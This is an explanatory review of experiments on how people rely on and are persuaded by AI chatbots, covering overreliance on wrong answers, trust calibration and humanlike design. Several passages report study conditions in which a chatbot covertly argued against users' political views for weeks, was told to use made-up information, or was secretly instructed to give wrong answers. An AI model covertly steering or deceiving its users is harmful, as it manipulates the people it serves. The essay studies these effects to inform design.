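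In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, always with a short justification.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

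Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people without AI (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, their term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 73% of the time. They count all of these cases as surrender.

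That count includes people who would have made the same mistake alone. In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer and followed it 80% of the time, so they gave its wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. But accuracy on these puzzles was only about 14 percentage points lower than without AI, so on average about one in three of the wrong answers people took from the chatbot replaced a right one. By the strict definition, the other two thirds weren't overreliance. The data also can't show how much thought people gave a puzzle before agreeing with the chatbot.

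Having the chatbot available also improved people's accuracy overall. Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, their accuracy was about 51%, compared with 46% for people without it. A chatbot that is right half the time can help on puzzles that people usually get wrong.

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI. They also completed a need-for-cognition questionnaire and a two-minute test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer, and people who scored one standard deviation higher on fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds. Need for cognition had no clear relation to following wrong answers once people had consulted the chatbot, but people who scored high on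 it consulted the chatbot less and solved more of the puzzles that the chatbot got wrong.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence did. This may not conflict with the earlier result, because the analysis covered right and wrong answers together. If intelligent people follow more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, their overall rate of following would be about average, like Tom's in the boiler example.

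Shaw and Nave combined the experiments and compared participants' accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. The gap was larger among people who trusted AI more, smaller among people with higher fluid intelligence, and slightly smaller among those who scored high on need for cognition. But the puzzles test reasoning, so people with higher fluid intelligence would solve more of them without help. This may largely explain why their accuracy depended less on the AI's answers.

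In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had got each puzzle right. Among those who consulted the chatbot, these participants rejected its wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, and followed its right answers slightly more often. They were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas trust makes people accept more of both. The experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback.

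### Films, wrong advice and "I don't know"

People sometimes have a third option, admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong about these details.

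In one of the experiments, participants without AI said "I don't know" or something similar 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those with AI. Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2%. People with AI therefore answered more questions but got fewer right. They must have accepted wrong advice on some questions they would otherwise have got right, which is overreliance even by the strict definition.

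People with AI were also far more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, they averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. The gap isn't just because people without AI declined to answer more often. They declined only 17% of the time in that experiment, and even if they had rated their confidence at zero each time, it would have averaged only about 36 when they did answer.

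The researchers then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no charge for declining. In the first experiment with payments, people without AI got 33% right and declined 21% of the time, while people with AI got 17% right and declined 2% of the time. At these rates, the average participant would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. The payments made people consult the AI a little less and get more answers right. But in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, people with AI declined only 7% of the time when money was at stake, compared with 39% for people without it.

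Perceived competence could explain this behaviour. Someone who believes an AI is right nine times out of ten should use its answer even when mistakes cost money, and participants could not have known that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong. The newer models Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about all but the hardest question, so a high opinion of AI on film trivia isn't unreasonable.

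The researchers didn't report participants' opinions of the AI, though, and they list other possible explanations. People may see less downside to committing to an answer when they already have one at hand, or a fluent answer may suppress the doubt that would normally make them pause. When no money was at stake, people with the AI declined to answer only 1% to 6% of the time, so differences in their opinions of it could hardly have predicted who would decline.

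### How much perceived competence adds

None of these experiments asked people how competent they thought the AI was before showing them its answers, but several measured trust, the closest available substitute. Among dermatologists, people who could search the web, and people solving puzzles, those who trusted the AI more accepted more wrong answers.

Differences in thinking style or knowledge don't seem to explain this. Yazan and colleagues adjusted their estimates for participants' confidence, familiarity with the subject and self-rated knowledge of chatbots. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the correlations between trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence were all below 0.2 in size, so adjusting for thinking style would probably change the trust result very little. A bigger concern is that all three teams asked about trust after people had used the AI, so accepting its answers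 may have raised their stated trust.

If perceived competence leads people to accept wrong answers only by making them trust the AI, it must correlate with accepting them more weakly than trust does. Trust explained about 4% of the variance in RSR among the dermatologists, so perceived competence would explain even less. It might explain more in the other two experiments, where trust had stronger effects, or if people's opinion of the AI's competence on a particular question matters separately from their general trust.

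Whether people accept wrong answers probably depends more on the kind of task and their own skill than on how competent they think the chatbot is. The table compares how people responded to right and wrong advice in four of the experiments.

| Task | Wrong answers that right advice corrected | Right answers that survived wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 10% | 86% |
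| Reasoning puzzles | about 46% | about 69% |
| Country populations | about 59% | about 43% |
| Details in films | not tested | about 33% |

The figures for puzzles and films are rougher than the others because the researchers didn't record what each person would have answered alone, and instead compared groups with and without AI. For example, 27.5% of answers about films were right without AI and 9.2% with it, which suggests that people kept about a third of the answers they would have gotten right alone. The puzzle figures also include people who never consulted the chatbot, which makes its influence look smaller.

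The share of right answers that people kept despite wrong advice therefore ranges from about a third to more than four fifths. Among dermatologists, one extra point of trust on a five-point scale lowered this share by only about seven percentage points. The experiments also differed in other ways, so differences in skill can't explain the whole range. For instance, the dermatologists and the people judging populations had to answer before seeing any advice, while those answering questions about films could consult the AI first. But since the dermatologists and the people judging populations both answered first, this can't explain the large gap between those two groups.

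The studies disagree most clearly about thinking style. Need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, gave some protection against wrong answers to puzzles but made no difference among dermatologists. This may be because thinking hard can expose a wrong answer to a puzzle but can't reveal what colour a uniform was in a film, and may not help much with a skin lesion when the AI gives no reasons. If so, people who enjoy thinking will resist a chatbot's mistakes mainly when they can find them by working through the problem themselves.

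## Whether these judgments predict being persuaded

There is little evidence on whether a chatbot is more persuasive to people who think more highly of it, mainly because few experiments have been designed to find out. We might expect it to change Maria's opinions more than Tom's, since she thinks more highly of it. When a chatbot argues that the government should pay everyone a basic income, researchers measure how far people's opinions move, because there is no agreed right answer to check, as there is for the colour of a team's uniform.

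### Seeming persuasive and being persuasive

Studies of persuasion measure three things that are easy to confuse. *Perceived persuasiveness* is how persuasive people say a chatbot is. The *average effect* is how far it moves opinions compared with a control group. *Moderation* is whether it moves some people further than others. A chatbot that moved everyone by five points would have a clear average effect but no moderation, so knowing what Maria and Tom thought of it wouldn't help predict which of them would move further.

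To test moderation, researchers need a control group for each kind of person. Suppose that people's opinions move towards the chatbot's position by these amounts on a 100-point scale (the numbers are invented):

| | Talked with the chatbot | Didn't talk with it | Effect of talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated it highly beforehand | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Rated it poorly beforehand | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Looking only at those who talked with the chatbot, we would conclude that it persuaded its admirers more. In fact it persuaded them less, because their opinions were already moving for other reasons. The usual analysis is

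change in opinion = a + b × talked + c × rating + d × talked × rating

where *talked* is 1 for people who had the conversation and 0 for everyone else. The interaction *d* is how much further the conversation moves someone for each extra point in their rating. If everyone talks with the chatbot, *talked* is always 1, and no analysis can separate *c* from *d*.

Estimating an interaction also takes far more people than estimating an average effect. If half of N people talk with the chatbot and opinions are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the average effect is about 2/√N. The standard error of the difference in effect between two halves of the sample is twice that, about 4/√N, because each half's effect is estimated from half as many people and both estimates are uncertain.

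In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. A study would need about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If admirers moved by 0.45 and doubters by 0.27, it would need about 3,900 for the same chance of detecting the difference. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions reduces both numbers, but detecting the difference still takes 16 times as many people.

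### What the chatbot calls itself

Researchers can change what people think of a persuader by relabeling it, without changing its arguments. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 people to four groups. Two groups talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It called itself a human in one group and an AI in the other. A third group watched a teacher make the case on video, and a fourth watched an unrelated video.

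Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that remained five weeks later. The teacher's video did about as well. The chatbot that called itself human was no more persuasive than the one that called itself an AI:

| | Difference in persuasion | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
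| Immediately | 0.00 | 0.033 | −0.065 to 0.065 |
| After five weeks | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.056 to 0.092 |

The intervals are the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The immediate result rules out a label effect larger than about a fifth of the chatbot's total effect. The later result is less informative, because 0.092 is almost half of the effect that remained by then.

The experiment varied what the chatbot claimed to be, and some people may not have believed the claim. An average effect of zero could also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. If Maria trusts machines more than people and Tom does the reverse, the label could change how much each of them is persuaded without changing the average.

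Other experiments have had similar results. Chen, Kalla and colleagues cite a paper by Gallegos and colleagues which, according to its title, found that labelling messages as AI-generated "does not reduce their persuasive effects". They also cite Boissin and colleagues, who found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human.

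A label that casts doubt on the chatbot's honesty may matter more. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison, which found that language models are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. Perceiving bias is a judgment about integrity, which could affect persuasion even if judgments of humanlikeness don't.

Giving a chatbot a name and a backstory didn't help it raise money in a small experiment by Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues (2024), *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* They had 76 students chat with an animal charity's chatbot, which was secretly a researcher typing from a script. For some students, the chatbot was named "Benji" and had a backstory about loving animals and working at the charity for two years. But about 82% of the students pledged the whole $10 they might win in a raffle, which left almost no room for the name and backstory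 to increase donations.

### Ratings of persuasiveness and changes of opinion

Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on people's ratings of how persuasive chatbots are when it assessed the political risks of its o1 model. They cite earlier research on messages in general, which found that perceived and actual effectiveness are rarely correlated.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, found that a chatbot people judge more competent can even persuade them less. They had 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spend a few minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. Participants answered four questions about the topic before the discussion. Afterwards, they rated the chatbot and then answered the same questions again.

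People rated the chatbot as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. The correlation between their earlier support for the proposal and the chatbot's perceived persuasiveness was 0.27 when it argued for the proposal and −0.25 when it argued against. Yet people's opinions moved more when it disagreed with them. If Maria already wants higher taxes for the rich, she may find a chatbot that argues for them very convincing without changing her mind. Tom, who opposes them, may think its arguments mediocre but still shift his opinion slightly.

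Part of this pattern may be due to *regression to the mean*. Someone whose first answer happens to be unusually enthusiastic will probably give a more moderate one the second time, whatever happens in between. That change looks like persuasion if the chatbot argued against the proposal, and like a failure to persuade if it argued in favour. Everyone in the experiment talked with a chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

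On average, opinions moved about 0.2 points on a five-point scale toward the side the chatbot argued. This average effect is less likely to be an artifact of regression to the mean, which should largely cancel out because the researchers chose the chatbot's side at random.

The experiment also compares situations more than people. Among those who disagreed with the chatbot, the ones who found it most persuasive may still have changed their views the most. Eder and colleagues' results show that perceived persuasiveness is a bad way to compare a chatbot that agrees with its users and one that doesn't, but it could still be useful for comparing Maria and Tom when both disagree with the same chatbot.

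Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found that participants' opinions changed even though their ratings of the chatbots did not differ. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgment towards the other side of the scale, and others with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters.

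| Judgments of immorality | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

Judgments of the other acts barely changed. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally convincing (p = 0.434) and about equally likeable, which the researchers take as a sign that people were unaware of the influence.

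That conclusion goes too far. With 53 people, the study would often have missed a difference in ratings smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. Calling a chatbot "convincing" may also mean something different when it has only chatted about non-moral matters. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ones up, regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions, although Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out.

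People can notice persuasion and still be moved by it. After Velez and colleagues' openly persuasive conversation, participants were much more likely than those who had chatted about something else to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (1.55 standard deviations) and that it was biased (1.28). The same conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

### Ratings that follow the decision

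*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that people who rated a chatbot as more persuasive were more likely to have given money or picked a hotel it promoted. In the experiment, 274 Americans each used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options. The money was imaginary, but participants were asked to treat it as real.

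However, they gave that rating after making their decision. If Maria has just handed over $60, she can easily explain why by calling the chatbot persuasive. Tom, who has just refused, has good evidence that it wasn't persuasive, at least to him. The same problem affects another finding in the study, that people who said they had relied on their own judgment complied less often, because someone who has just turned down a request will naturally say they used their own judgment.

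Every participant also faced a persuasive chatbot, so the study can't separate people the chatbot persuaded from people who would have acted the same way without it. About three quarters of the charity group donated, and some of them probably like giving to children's charities and thought well of a chatbot that asked them to.

The experiment contains a better test, because half of the participants first took a short course on how language models work. The course made people less likely to comply, yet they tended to rate the chatbots as *more* persuasive. Among people booking hotels, 60% of those who hadn't taken the course picked a promoted hotel, compared with 45% of those who had. Their average persuasiveness ratings were 4.4 and 5.2 out of 7, respectively. If finding a chatbot persuasive made people comply, the course should have increased compliance, unless something else it taught them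 outweighed this effect.

### Who moves furthest

People's opinion of the topic is a better-established predictor of persuasion than their opinion of the chatbot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, in which chatbots running on 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points on average on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

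This is stronger evidence than Eder and colleagues' result because the control group shows how much people's opinions change without persuasion. Part of the explanation is that someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can move up by only ten points.

People who disagree with a chatbot can still be persuaded by it. In experiments such as Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), chatbots argue against conspiracy theories that participants believe. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 standard deviations on average. But this average doesn't show which believers change their minds most.

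People who hold an opinion strongly may be somewhat harder to persuade. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of universal basic income. The open conversation moved people with strong views somewhat less, although this result depended on how the researchers analyzed the data. It moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, so the side someone starts on can matter too.

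There is much less evidence about trust in AI. Velez and colleagues measured trust before trying to persuade anyone and had a control group, which is the right design. Their participants used a custom chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This version shifted the views of people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those of the others by 0.021.

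This apparent threefold difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The p-value implies that the true difference is plausibly anywhere from −0.05 to 0.13. The average effect was 0.034, so we can't tell from this experiment whether trust makes no difference or a difference several times the average effect. Detecting a difference of 0.039 would take roughly 26,000 people. Testing trust with the open conversation would be far easier, because its effect was ten times larger.

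Fan and colleagues also measured trust in AI beforehand. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with 1.18 times the odds of complying, but the confidence interval ran from 0.94 to 1.48, which is consistent with no link or a fairly strong one. The study also had no comparison group without a persuasive chatbot, so it can't show whether trust changed the chatbot's effect. Trusting people may simply be more generous.

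*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closest to testing whether perceived competence predicts persuasion. It measured trust in a chatbot's competence separately from emotional trust. Higher competence trust was associated with more change on its measure of persuasion, and higher emotional trust with less, with standardised coefficients of about 0.2 in size. Colombatto and colleagues similarly found that people who think a chatbot is intelligent take its advice more often, while those who think it can feel take it less often.

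The resemblance may be a coincidence. The two kinds of trust probably overlap, and an analysis that includes two overlapping ratings can give them coefficients with opposite signs even if neither matters much. The coefficients were also only moderately significant (p = 0.030 and 0.015). Even if accurate, a coefficient of 0.2 would leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

In the same study, people with higher AI literacy trusted the chatbot's competence less, but the link between literacy and persuasion was not significant. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded people's political knowledge and trust in AI, but their analyses concentrate on the chatbots. The supplement to their published paper has sections on model size, training and prompts, but none on whether knowledgeable or trusting people were persuaded more. Their data, from almost 77,000 participants, may be the best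 available for answering that question.

They did let some chatbots use this information, along with people's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, to choose more persuasive arguments. Across all the methods they tried, personalisation added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5. This suggests that knowing whether someone trusts AI does little to help a chatbot choose what to say, though it doesn't show that everyone is equally easy to persuade.

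### What moved people instead

What the chatbot said made a clearer difference. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the chatbots one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values, or provide facts and evidence. Chatbots told to provide facts moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an extra shift in opinion of about 0.3 points.

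Conversation also moved people 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Training helped too. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the researchers would expect from using a hundred times as much computing power to build a model.

One rating did track persuasion. After the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Instructions that raised this rating also made the chatbots more persuasive. The table shows results from the third experiment for chatbots told to use facts. The accuracy column gives the share of claims that an AI fact-checker rated more accurate than not.

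| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | "Learned a lot" | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 22 | 72% | 79 | 15.5 points |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 28 | 62% | 80 | 15.4 points |
| Grok-3 | 35 | 45% | 75 | 11.8 points |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 11 | 84% | 72 | 10.4 points |

Grok-3 made the most claims but was only the third most persuasive, so making more claims isn't enough to persuade people more. How much people felt they had learned matches the order of persuasiveness better than the number of claims does, though four models are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Feeling that you have learned something is also a poor guide to whether what you were told is true. People who talked with Grok-3 rated it slightly higher on this than people who talked with the older GPT-4o rated that model, even though more than half of Grok-3's claims were inaccurate.

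False claims don't seem to have made the chatbots persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a chatbot that makes many factual claims starts to run out of true ones.

"I feel like I learned a lot" is a judgment of one conversation that people made afterwards, so it may partly reflect having changed their minds. We also can't tell from it whether Maria's opinion of the chatbot beforehand would have predicted how much her views changed.

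Whether using facts makes a model more persuasive may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared seven newer models, disputes the idea that telling a model to use information generally makes it more persuasive. According to Velez and colleagues, the same research found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tend to be more persuasive than those from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

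Style can also persuade people without improving their opinion of the chatbot. In *Personalized to Persuade*, making a chatbot warmer or fitting its answers to the user's context affected persuasion but had no significant effect on either kind of trust. This suggests that the changes didn't work by making people trust the chatbot more.

Outside an experiment, persuasion may depend most on whether a persuasive conversation happens at all. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it is easy to bring up when people talk about jobs or money, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Even so, the chatbot mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned. When the topic did come up, the sentences about it typically totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

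Over eight weeks, this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one extra person in a hundred changing sides on a proposal for $1,500 a month. The single open conversation had an effect equivalent to 21 extra people in a hundred changing sides. The rarity of encountering the arguments doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter them was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

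Perceived competence could affect how much people are persuaded by changing what they ask a chatbot. If Maria thinks the chatbot is brilliant, she may ask it how to vote, while Tom asks it only about boilers. She would then see more political arguments than he does, and could be persuaded more overall even if each argument moved them equally. Most experiments can't detect this because they assign everyone the same conversation. Few people seem to ask chatbots how to vote, though. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections, people asked for a voting recommendation in only about one in 10,000 American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

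### Training people to resist

If people's opinions of a chatbot made them easier to persuade, teaching them about AI might protect them by changing those opinions. In Fan and colleagues' course, people played a language model in training by predicting the next word in a sentence, copying example answers and picking the responses that a reward system rated higher. Some of the examples showed how models learn to manipulate people or appeal to their emotions. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

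| Share who complied | Video | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 76% | 69% |
| Money for no particular cause | 32% | 26% |
| Promoted hotel | 60% | 45% |
| All three | 59% | 48% |

The course reduced the odds of complying by 42% after adjustment for differences between the groups. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.045), and the unadjusted gap of 11 percentage points could plausibly be from slightly below zero to 23. The course also seems to have made people less willing to give to a real charity, which isn't clearly an improvement.

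The course doesn't seem to have worked by lowering people's opinion of AI, since trust in AI fell about as much after the video as after the course. The course raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who complied. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, so real knowledge may still have helped. The examples of manipulation may also have made people warier, in which case a simple warning might work as well as a lesson on how models learn.

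A shorter intervention may be enough for political arguments. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Orchinik and Rand report that a "light-touch" AI literacy intervention helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

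## Calibrated trust and how to design for people who differ

People who trust a chatbot more accept more of its right answers and more of its wrong ones, so designers can't help much by simply raising or lowering trust. They usually aim for *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the chatbot is, both overall and from one answer to the next.

The idea of calibrated trust is older than chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on machines such as autopilots and navigation systems, and described cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't notice that its navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

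Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and *resolution* as how closely trust follows differences in the machine's ability. If a machine's performance goes from excellent to poor and a user's trust barely changes, the resolution is low. A chatbot user needs both, because someone can know exactly how often a chatbot is right without knowing which answers to check.

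### Two users and one warning

Suppose a chatbot answers 75% of yes-or-no questions about boilers correctly, while Maria and Tom each get 60% right on their own. Maria thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and Tom thinks 65%. They know their own accuracy but can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Since both think it is more accurate than they are, both follow it every time and get 75% right, even though Maria overrates it and Tom underrates it.

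The company then adds a warning about mistakes, which lowers both beliefs by 15 percentage points.

| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the chatbot before the warning | 90% | 65% |
| Own accuracy before the warning | 75% | 75% |
| Belief about the chatbot after the warning | 75% | 50% |
| Own accuracy after the warning | 75% | 60% |

The warning corrects Maria's overestimate exactly, but it doesn't change any of her choices because 75% is still higher than 60%. It also makes Tom, who was already too sceptical, reject an adviser that is better than he is, so his accuracy falls by 15 points.

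Now suppose half the chatbot's answers are 95% reliable and the other half 55% reliable, which still averages 75%, and a label shows which are which. If Maria and Tom believe the labels, they will follow the chatbot on the reliable half and use their own judgment on the rest. Both then get (95 + 60) ÷ 2 = 77.5% right, and the company doesn't need to know what either thought of the chatbot beforehand.

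The gain over always following the chatbot is small because Maria and Tom are only slightly better than it on the weaker half. The gain also depends on accurate labels. If more than one answer in eight has the wrong label, the chatbot is right more than 60% of the time even on answers labelled unreliable, and Maria and Tom would do better to ignore the labels and always follow the chatbot.

### What models know and what people think they know

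A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and researchers can already read off the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. This *model confidence* could serve as a label. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared it with human judgment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

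The researchers call the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence the *calibration gap*. To measure how well each kind of confidence matched the model's accuracy, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy than people's confidence was. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

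Part of that overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers selected them so that model confidence would range evenly from low to high, which meant GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they might overestimate a chatbot less on the questions they normally ask.

The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people's and models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Someone who said "75%" every time about a chatbot that is right 75% of the time would have perfect calibration but a discrimination score of 0.5. Model confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people scored about 0.6.

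The labels in Maria and Tom's example would score about 0.77 by the same measure, so these models had roughly enough information to produce them. But the models' explanations conveyed very little of that information. The even spread of confidence probably made the models score higher than they would on ordinary questions, and all three models are now old.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest answers about nine. People were more confident in longer answers but no better at telling which were right. Their discrimination scores averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest answers. A chatbot that gives long answers may therefore gain trust it doesn't deserve.

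People responded sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure". The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence, by analysing only the cases where it did. Both gaps became smaller, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Few participants knew the subjects well enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

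Model confidence can also be wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that many familiar failures are cases of misplaced confidence, such as stating firmly that "strawberry" contains two Rs. If a model is confident about an answer like that, a label based on its confidence would mark the answer as not needing a check.

### Whether a less humanlike chatbot would prevent mistakes

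Another common proposal is to make chatbots seem less human. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that empathetic replies and social pleasantries can lead users to think a system more competent than it is. They suggest reducing some humanlike features, such as typing indicators, depending on what the chatbot is for. The argument behind such proposals runs roughly as follows:

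1. Humanlike design makes people see a chatbot as more humanlike.
2. Seeing a chatbot as more humanlike makes people trust it more.
3. Trusting a chatbot more makes people accept more of its wrong answers.
4. Therefore, less humanlike design would make people accept fewer wrong answers.

Design affects how humanlike people find a chatbot, at least on average. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiments, the most humanlike version of a chatbot raised these ratings by about a third of a standard deviation.

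The link between humanlikeness and trust is much weaker. Those experiments found no overall increase in trust, and other research is mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, five of which concerned humanlike qualities. In one of the five, making an AI's explanations humanlike made no difference to trust. In another, describing an AI as human affected whether people took its advice, but this effect appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how competent the AI seemed.

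The link may hold for some people and some chatbots. Regular users of voice assistants who saw their assistant as more human also thought it had more integrity, though this is only a correlation. Another study in the review found that warmth built more trust than competence did when a chatbot was humanlike, and the reverse when it was machinelike. Most of this evidence is self-reported, since 24 of the 33 studies measured trust only by asking people.

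The link between trust and accepting wrong answers is better supported, though it may not be causal. People who trust a chatbot more also accept more of its right answers, which the argument leaves out.

Even if all three links were causal, the combined effect would probably be tiny. Suppose a redesign lowers perceived humanlikeness by 0.33 standard deviations, each standard deviation of humanlikeness raises trust by 0.3 (an invented figure), and each standard deviation of trust raises acceptance of wrong answers by 0.2, as it did among the dermatologists. The redesign would then reduce acceptance of wrong answers by about 0.02 standard deviations (0.33 × 0.3 × 0.2).

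Less humanlike design might still directly reduce how often people accept wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues' warm chatbot and Mizrak and colleagues' friendlier message both made people accept more of them, perhaps because people give way more easily to someone polite. This effect might have nothing to do with trust. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists thought less of advice labeled as AI but relied on it just as much.

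Removing warmth would probably prevent some useful corrections too. If Maria and Tom's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the chatbot is right when they are wrong on 30% of questions (0.75 × 0.4), and wrong when they are right on 15% (0.25 × 0.6). If a colder manner made them equally less willing to accept right and wrong advice, they would miss two corrections for every mistake they avoided. The change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more than twice as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

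Defenders of less humanlike design can reply that some mistakes are harmful enough to justify less reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six invented citations, and people who might follow unsafe medical advice. But high stakes don't always favour less reliance. The dermatologists missed corrections far more often than they made new mistakes, and wrongly dismissing a warning about skin cancer can do as much harm as wrongly accepting a reassurance.

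Emotional use is a stronger reason to tone down humanlike features. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that people may become attached to chatbots and neglect other people, which could happen even if every answer were accurate. Guingrich and Graziano's experiment with Replika found no overall effect on people's social lives, but it lasted only three weeks, and an average could hide harm to a few users.

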